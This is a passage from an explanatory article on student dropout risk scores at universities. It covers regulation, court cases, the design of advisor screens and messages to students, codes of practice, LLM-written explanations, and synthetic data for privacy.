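Colorado's act will require vendors of covered tools to describe their training data, known limitations and proper use. It also voids contract terms that protect a vendor or university from liability for its own discriminatory decisions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises organisations to review their vendor contracts immediately.

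Students and journalists can request information about risk scores under state public-records laws, which generally cover public universities but not private ones. The Markup obtained its figures on race and risk this way. A requester can ask for the contract, the list of inputs, the advisors' training slides and counts of students by race and risk level. FERPA prevents the university from releasing identifiable records, and vendors often claim that their models are trade secrets. A university also can't release records it doesn't have. Administrators at Texas A&M didn't know race was an input, so a requester there would have had to look for it in the contract and the vendor's reports.

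### Complaints and court cases

No court appears to have ruled on a university's risk score, and there is little federal guidance on predictive advising. In July 2025 the Department of Education told grant recipients that they could spend federal money on AI, including AI for advising, if they followed existing law.

The closest federal complaint involves a school district rather than a university. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used students' grades and attendance to list children it thought might become criminals. In 2021 the Department of Education opened an investigation into whether the district had broken FERPA by sharing the records.

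A case from Houston is more useful to a student who loses her place at a university. The city's school district judged teachers partly by scores from a private company's secret formula. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their claim to trial because they could lose their jobs over scores they had no way to check for errors. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

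The teachers relied on the constitutional right to due process, which public universities must also respect. Students have less protection than employees when the reasons are academic. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a medical school did not need to hold a hearing before dismissing a student for poor work, since it had warned her and had decided carefully and deliberately. Anna could probably meet that standard, but it would be much harder for Ben, who refused 97 students in an afternoon.

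## What should advisors see, and what should students be told?

Lena's score is 55%, her university flags students at 50%, and her advisor has 350 students. The university could put that score in front of the advisor in either of these ways:

| | Red label | Fuller screen |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | HIGH RISK | Suggested: call Lena this week |
| Estimate | None | Of past students with scores like hers, 45% to 65% left without a degree |
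| Reasons | None | Failed 2 courses; fees unpaid; no login for 1 week |
| Gaps in the data | None | No records of illness, paid work or family circumstances |
| Errors | None | About half the students on this list stay and succeed. The model misses 4 in 10 of those who leave |
| Next step | None | Ask how the term is going. Check whether the unpaid bill blocks her enrolment |
| Advisor's response | None | Called / No call needed (pick a reason) / Record is wrong |

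The fuller screen names the outcome, which the red label leaves out, and gives a range. Suppose 100 past students scored about 55%, and 55 of them left. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%. With 1,000 students, the range would be 52% to 58%. Lena's range includes the cutoff, so her advisor can see that she is a borderline case.

The error rates are for the model described earlier. The model is also 79% accurate, but students in the German experiment gave accuracy almost no weight when they judged fairness. A count of wrong flags is more relevant to the advisor's decision.

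Seeing the reasons for a score lets an advisor discount the week Lena spent in hospital, but it can also make people more likely to accept a wrong prediction. The list of gaps is meant to prompt questions. The University of Surrey accepts in its *Code of practice for Student Learning Analytics* (2025) that analytics can never give a complete picture of a student's learning.

The next step follows a suggestion from the Dutch trial's researchers that counsellors may need recommended ways of helping. *Beyond classical and contemporary models* (2025) goes further, describing software that searches distance learners' comments for signs of stress and fills in a template for staff. The example message quotes a student who feels isolated, gives a risk of 0.78 and suggests a mentoring group. Students may not expect anyone to use their course comments this way. Lena's next step is a question because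 the model can't identify why her fees are unpaid.

### A score, or only a prompt to call?

The university could remove the estimate and keep the suggested call. The advisor would phone Lena whether the estimate was 55% or 95%, so the number adds little to that decision. Removing it would also prevent anyone from later citing it as grounds for refusing to let her enrol again. Surrey works roughly this way. Its staff look for triggers, such as a student dropping two engagement levels in a short time or repeatedly submitting work late, and the university tells staff that these are "simply an indication that should be explored".

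But hiding the score doesn't stop it from deciding who gets a call. An advisor who has time for 40 of her 90 flags also needs some way to choose, and without the estimates she may treat a student at 51% and a student at 95% alike. (Risk is an imperfect guide here, since the students at highest risk may not be the ones a call would help.)

The list of students to call should probably show only the prompt and the reasons, with the estimate and error rates one click away. This order also fits the LADA tests, in which experienced advisors studied the record first and novices focused on the traffic light.

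### Letting the user choose how much to see

Fedele, Punzi and Tramacere (2024), in *The ALTAI checklist as a tool to assess ethical and legal implications*, would leave the choice to the user. They built a system that predicts school grades and assessed it against ALTAI, a checklist for trustworthy AI written by an expert group appointed by the European Commission. Its 80 questions cover seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability, and call for reasoned answers.

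A teacher can ask this system for the prediction alone, for the prediction with its probability, or for both with reasons and counterfactuals. For student 367, who is predicted to fail, the first level shows "fail" or a grade of 8 out of 20. The second adds the probability of failing, which is 89% in one model and 75% in another. The third shows that the student's earlier grades influenced the prediction most. In the model that predicts the exact grade, sex and age come next, but their influence is small.

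A teacher who stopped at either of the first two levels would never learn about sex and age. Fedele and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is a good argument against making the reasons optional. The people least inclined to question a prediction seem likely to choose the level that gives them the least reason to question it. Advisors could reasonably choose whether to open a detailed chart, but everyone who sees the estimate should also see the error rates and data gaps.

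The system is only a proof of concept. Fedele and colleagues trained it on 649 students of Portuguese at two secondary schools in 2005–06. When they applied it to mathematics, its accuracy fell from 95% to 82% for predicting who would pass, and from 63% to 27% for predicting the band of a first-semester grade. They answered the checklist's questions about their own system and reported no test with teachers. Still, the exercise led them to several useful safeguards, including a yearly check of sensitive inputs, an ethics board and an outside person who collects teachers' complaints.

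### Reasons that nobody can change

Some reasons behind a risk score are things students can't change, such as Lena's two failed courses or another student's age. These give an advisor little to suggest, and they may discourage a student who reads them.

Leaving failed courses off the screen would misrepresent the model, because they account for 25 of the 40 points that separate Lena from the average student. Her advisor would think that a bill and one quiet week explained the whole score. If the registrar had recorded a failure by mistake, Lena would also lose the chance to point it out. A better screen would list what raised the estimate separately from what Lena could still do, such as retaking a course or paying the bill in instalments.

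Ethnicity, disability and other protected attributes are harder to decide on. Surrey keeps data with special legal protection off its dashboards and does not base decisions about individual students on them, though support staff may use them with a student's explicit consent. Ireland's National Forum for the Enhancement of Teaching and Learning takes another view, noting in its *Institutional Guide to Developing Enabling LA Policies* that universities can include sensitive data in a model without showing them to its users. It also counts family history in higher education as sensitive.

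An advisor arranging tutoring doesn't need to know that Lena has a disability, which is a good reason to hide such data. But if disability raised her score and the screen omitted it, the list of reasons would be false, and nobody reading it could tell. Surrey's rule avoids this problem because an attribute that isn't used in a score doesn't need to appear among the reasons. A university that does use such an attribute should show it to the student and to whoever audits the model. If it would be embarrassed to do that, it should probably remove the attribute from the model.

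### Overriding a flag

The University of Greenwich's *Learning analytics principles* rule out significant action on an individual student without human intervention. Advisors need the power to overrule a risk flag, because intervention means little without it. It is less clear whether they should have to record their reasons.

The records would show whether an advisor works like Anna or like Ben. They would also expose bad inputs. For example, if advisors keep dismissing students whose only risk factor is a recent change of programme, the developers should look at that input again.

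Asking advisors to explain their decisions in writing takes time and raises privacy problems. An advisor who spent three minutes on each of 90 flags would need four and a half hours. A note such as "in hospital" is health data, which the university must then protect. Advisors may also fear that managers will count their overrides, which is presumably why Surrey promises not to use analytics data to start investigations into staff performance.

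Advisors could record most disagreements with a flag by choosing from a short menu, with options such as "already in contact", "known temporary absence" and "record is wrong". For serious decisions, the university should also ask for a reason when the advisor agrees with the flag. If only disagreement takes effort, busy advisors will tend to agree.

### What Lena sees

In *Legal and Ethical Aspects of Using Learning Analytics* (2022), a white paper from the university alliance Circle U., staff from five European universities asked how to explain to a flagged student why the university had contacted her in particular, and whether she would see the contact as surveillance, but they did not settle on an answer.

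The simplest answer is to show Lena the advisor's screen. She could check the facts, and she and her advisor would start the meeting with the same information. Surrey gives students and staff similar engagement dashboards and lets students decide whether to compare themselves with their classmates. But Lena might read her estimate alone, with nobody to tell her how often such estimates are wrong.

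Under Jisc's 2015 code of practice, students should normally be able to see the metrics and labels attached to them. A university may withhold these from a student if it thinks seeing them would harm her, but it must show her the data if she asks. That exception is risky, because a student who doesn't know about a label won't ask to see it.

Lena could instead get the same facts in a different order. Her advisor might write:

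> Hello Lena. Each term the university looks at study records to find students who might want some help. You are on this term's list because you failed two courses, have an unpaid bill and didn't use the course system for a week. About half the students on the list stay and succeed. How are things going? We could talk about retaking a course or spreading the bill. If anything here is wrong, tell me and I'll ask for a correction. You can see everything we used, including the estimate, or we can go through it together.

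The message tells her that an estimate exists and how to see it, without mentioning 55%. The Irish guide calls for wording that encourages learning instead of threatening failure, and that makes clear no student is destined to fail.

### Telling students what they could change

In *From Prediction to Persuasion*, a session listed by EDUCAUSE, Addington (2026) proposed having software turn feature attributions into personal messages with specific steps for the student. But the student may not be able to act on the factors that moved the score.

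In *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R*, Le, Abel and Laforge (2026) try to keep such advice feasible. They used Open University records to predict, 7 or 14 days ahead, whether a student would pass the next assessment. For each student, the software looks for the least demanding plan that would raise the prediction above a target, choosing from actions such as reviewing quizzes, rereading course pages or attending a support session. It then checks that the plan fits before the deadline, stays within a limit on effort and doesn't require changing fixed traits.

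The software produced 127,972 plans, most of them with a single action. In a separate test on 200 cases, every plan passed the basic checks, but 12.5% failed when the researchers also checked whether the activity was available at the right time. The plans were also unstable, scoring 0.66 on the researchers' stability measure after small changes to a student's data and only 0.23 after the model was retrained. A student could therefore get different advice after retraining without having changed anything.

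The average plan raised the predicted chance of passing by 38 points, though Le and colleagues don't claim that following a plan would help a real student.

Language models make this kind of advice easier to read. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the output of an explanation method and instructions drawn from social-science theories of explanation. They asked 114 students to imagine that the explanations were about their own courses, and the students preferred the language model's versions 89.5% of the time. But each choice offered three of those versions and one standard explanation, so picking at random would have favoured the language model 75% of the time.

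The students then chose what to do next, and the predicted performance of simulated students who took those actions rose by 14% to 21%. No real student's marks were involved. With one set of instructions, only 45% to 65% of the language model's reports relied solely on the explanation method's results, so a university would need to check such messages against the predictive model before sending them. Until someone tests this advice on real students, the safer messages are offers the university can fulfil, such as a tutoring slot or a payment plan.

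### Where the codes of practice differ

Most codes ask universities to state their purpose, limit access to the data and watch for bias, but the codes differ on consent and on how much to reveal about the model. Hendrik Drachsler and Wolfgang Greller's 2016 DELICATE checklist has eight points: determination, explain, legitimate, involve, consent, anonymise, technical and external. The Open University's *Using information to support student learning* explains to students the eight principles of the university's 2014 policy, one of which was that data should not wholly define a student.

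| | Consent | What students learn about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Jisc | For sensitive data, and normally again before each personal intervention | A clear description of the process, or the algorithm itself |
| Open University, 2014 | Once, at registration | The purpose and limits of the analysis |
| DELICATE | Before collecting data, with a way to opt out | The purpose, the data, how long the university keeps them and who sees them |
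| Irish principles | A right to opt out of interventions | The model's components and their weights |

The Irish row comes from the National Forum for the Enhancement of Teaching and Learning's *Proposed Learning Analytics Principles*. It requires the most openness, so a university that had bought a secret model could not comply. Publishing Lena's three weights would be easy, but few students would understand them without the kind of message her advisor sent.

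DELICATE's advice to anonymise suits the records developers use to train a model, but it can't apply to the advisor's screen, which has to name Lena to be useful.

The Open University's *Data Ethics Policy* (2023) replaced its 2014 policy. It covers AI aimed at selected staff and applicants as well as students, and proposals that need an ethical impact assessment may go to a data ethics group for an opinion. The university commits to using methods that others can understand "where possible", which favours interpretable models. But it promises openness only where this would not harm confidentiality or competitive advantage, and the new policy has no rule about consent to learning analytics.

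Circle U.'s white paper raises dilemmas but leaves the rules for later. The universities with experience of behavioural data did agree that they did not want to use Wi-Fi logins to see who was on campus. Surrey's code, by contrast, lists Wi-Fi data as a possible source of attendance records.

### Do universities follow them?

Plenty of evidence shows that universities adopt codes. Teesside University's *Learner Analytics Code of Practice* (2022) and Bournemouth University's *JISC Learning Analytics Code of Practice* (2023) both draw directly on Jisc's code. Surrey borrowed from the University of Leeds' *Code of practice on learning analytics* (2023), and the University of Adelaide's *Principles for using student information* repeats some of the Open University's wording.

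None of these universities' codes reports whether staff comply. Leeds scheduled a review for May 2024 and Bournemouth for October 2024, but the dates don't show that the reviews took place. Surrey promises to explain its data sources, its metrics and how to interpret them, but the appendix it refers readers to covers only the attendance system. Another appendix names some of the platforms used in the daily engagement score but doesn't give their weights.

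A university could check in an afternoon whether it follows its own code of practice. It would draw 50 past flags at random and count how many led to a recorded contact, how many of the flagged students had been told about the analytics beforehand, and how many of the staff who opened the students' records had a reason to.

### After the screen goes live

Advisors should be trained before they get access to risk scores, and the training should include examples of the system's mistakes. An advisor could work through 20 past cases, half of them wrong flags, and then see how many of the wrong flags she had accepted. According to the Irish guide, staff must also know what to do if a student mentions suicide, and where their own responsibility ends, because calls about missed work can uncover money trouble, illness and more serious problems.

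Fedele and colleagues recommend checking sensitive attributes every year. A university should also check the model's errors by group whenever it retrains the model or moves the cutoff. For small groups, this check needs several years of data. If the university flagged 40 disabled students and half the flags were wrong, the long-run share of wrong flags for that group could be from about 35% to 65%.

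Surrey lets students correct their data through their online record, but the correction also has to reach the score. If Lena failed only one course, her risk is 35% and she should drop off the list, but a dashboard that updates once a term would leave her there for months. The advisor's notes and any vendor copies need correcting too.

Jisc and Surrey ask universities to keep data only for clearly defined periods, but neither says how long those periods should be. Lena would benefit from a clean start next year, but nobody can check the model's accuracy if the university deletes the scores before it knows who graduated. The university could remove each score from the advisor's screen at the end of term, keep a copy without names until it knows the outcome, and then delete the copy too.

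Many vendors control the display, so the purchase contract should cover it. Besides the inputs, error rates and limits on reuse discussed earlier, the university should ask for the right to:

- remove colour labels, change the cutoff and put error rates on the screen
- have scores recalculated within days of a correction
- export every past score and override, so that it can run its own audits
- get its data back when the contract ends, and have the vendor delete its copies

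The Irish guide makes a similar point about access, because universities sometimes can't get their own data out of the systems they pay for. Circle U.'s working group adds that the contract should settle who owns the model and who maintains it.

### Can synthetic records protect privacy?

A university that wants outside help with its model could give developers synthetic records, which software generates to resemble real ones, instead of sharing the real records. Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Privacy Audit Workflow for Synthetic and Distilled Data in Dropout Support*, tested whether such data would lead a university to the same conclusions as the originals. They generated substitutes for 4,424 Portuguese higher-education records in several ways, trained models on each version, and tested the models on real students' records. They also estimated how dropout differed between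 students who were up to date with their fees and similar students who weren't.

| Training data | AUC on real students | Difference in dropout for students with fees up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.82 | −57 points |
| Distilled (compressed into 1,000 artificial records) | 0.80 | −37 |
| Synthetic, from a neural network | 0.80 | −30 |
| Synthetic, from a simpler statistical model | 0.76 | −13 |
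| Synthetic, strong formal privacy (ε = 1) | 0.75 | −68 |
| Synthetic, weak formal privacy (ε = 10) | Not reported | −48 |

All the versions agreed that students who had paid were less likely to leave, and all those with a reported AUC predicted reasonably well. But a university relying on the simpler statistical model would have seen less than a quarter of the original gap, and might have cut a payment-plan scheme as a result. (Even the original −57 points is an estimate from past records, so it doesn't prove that paying the bill keeps anyone enrolled.)

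Privacy and faithfulness to the original results also conflicted. The distilled records stayed fairly close to those results, but they were also the closest to real students' records. In the last two rows, ε measures a mathematical privacy guarantee. Roughly, including any one student's record can change the chance of a given output by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, but at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee. Across the three financial indicators that Zheng and colleagues examined, the ε = 10 version came closest to the original results.

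They consider synthetic data suitable for teaching, software demonstrations and workflow testing, but advise against using the ε = 10 version for decisions that affect students unless the university has checked the results against its original records. Advisors could therefore train on synthetic students, but the model behind Lena's score would still need testing on real ones.
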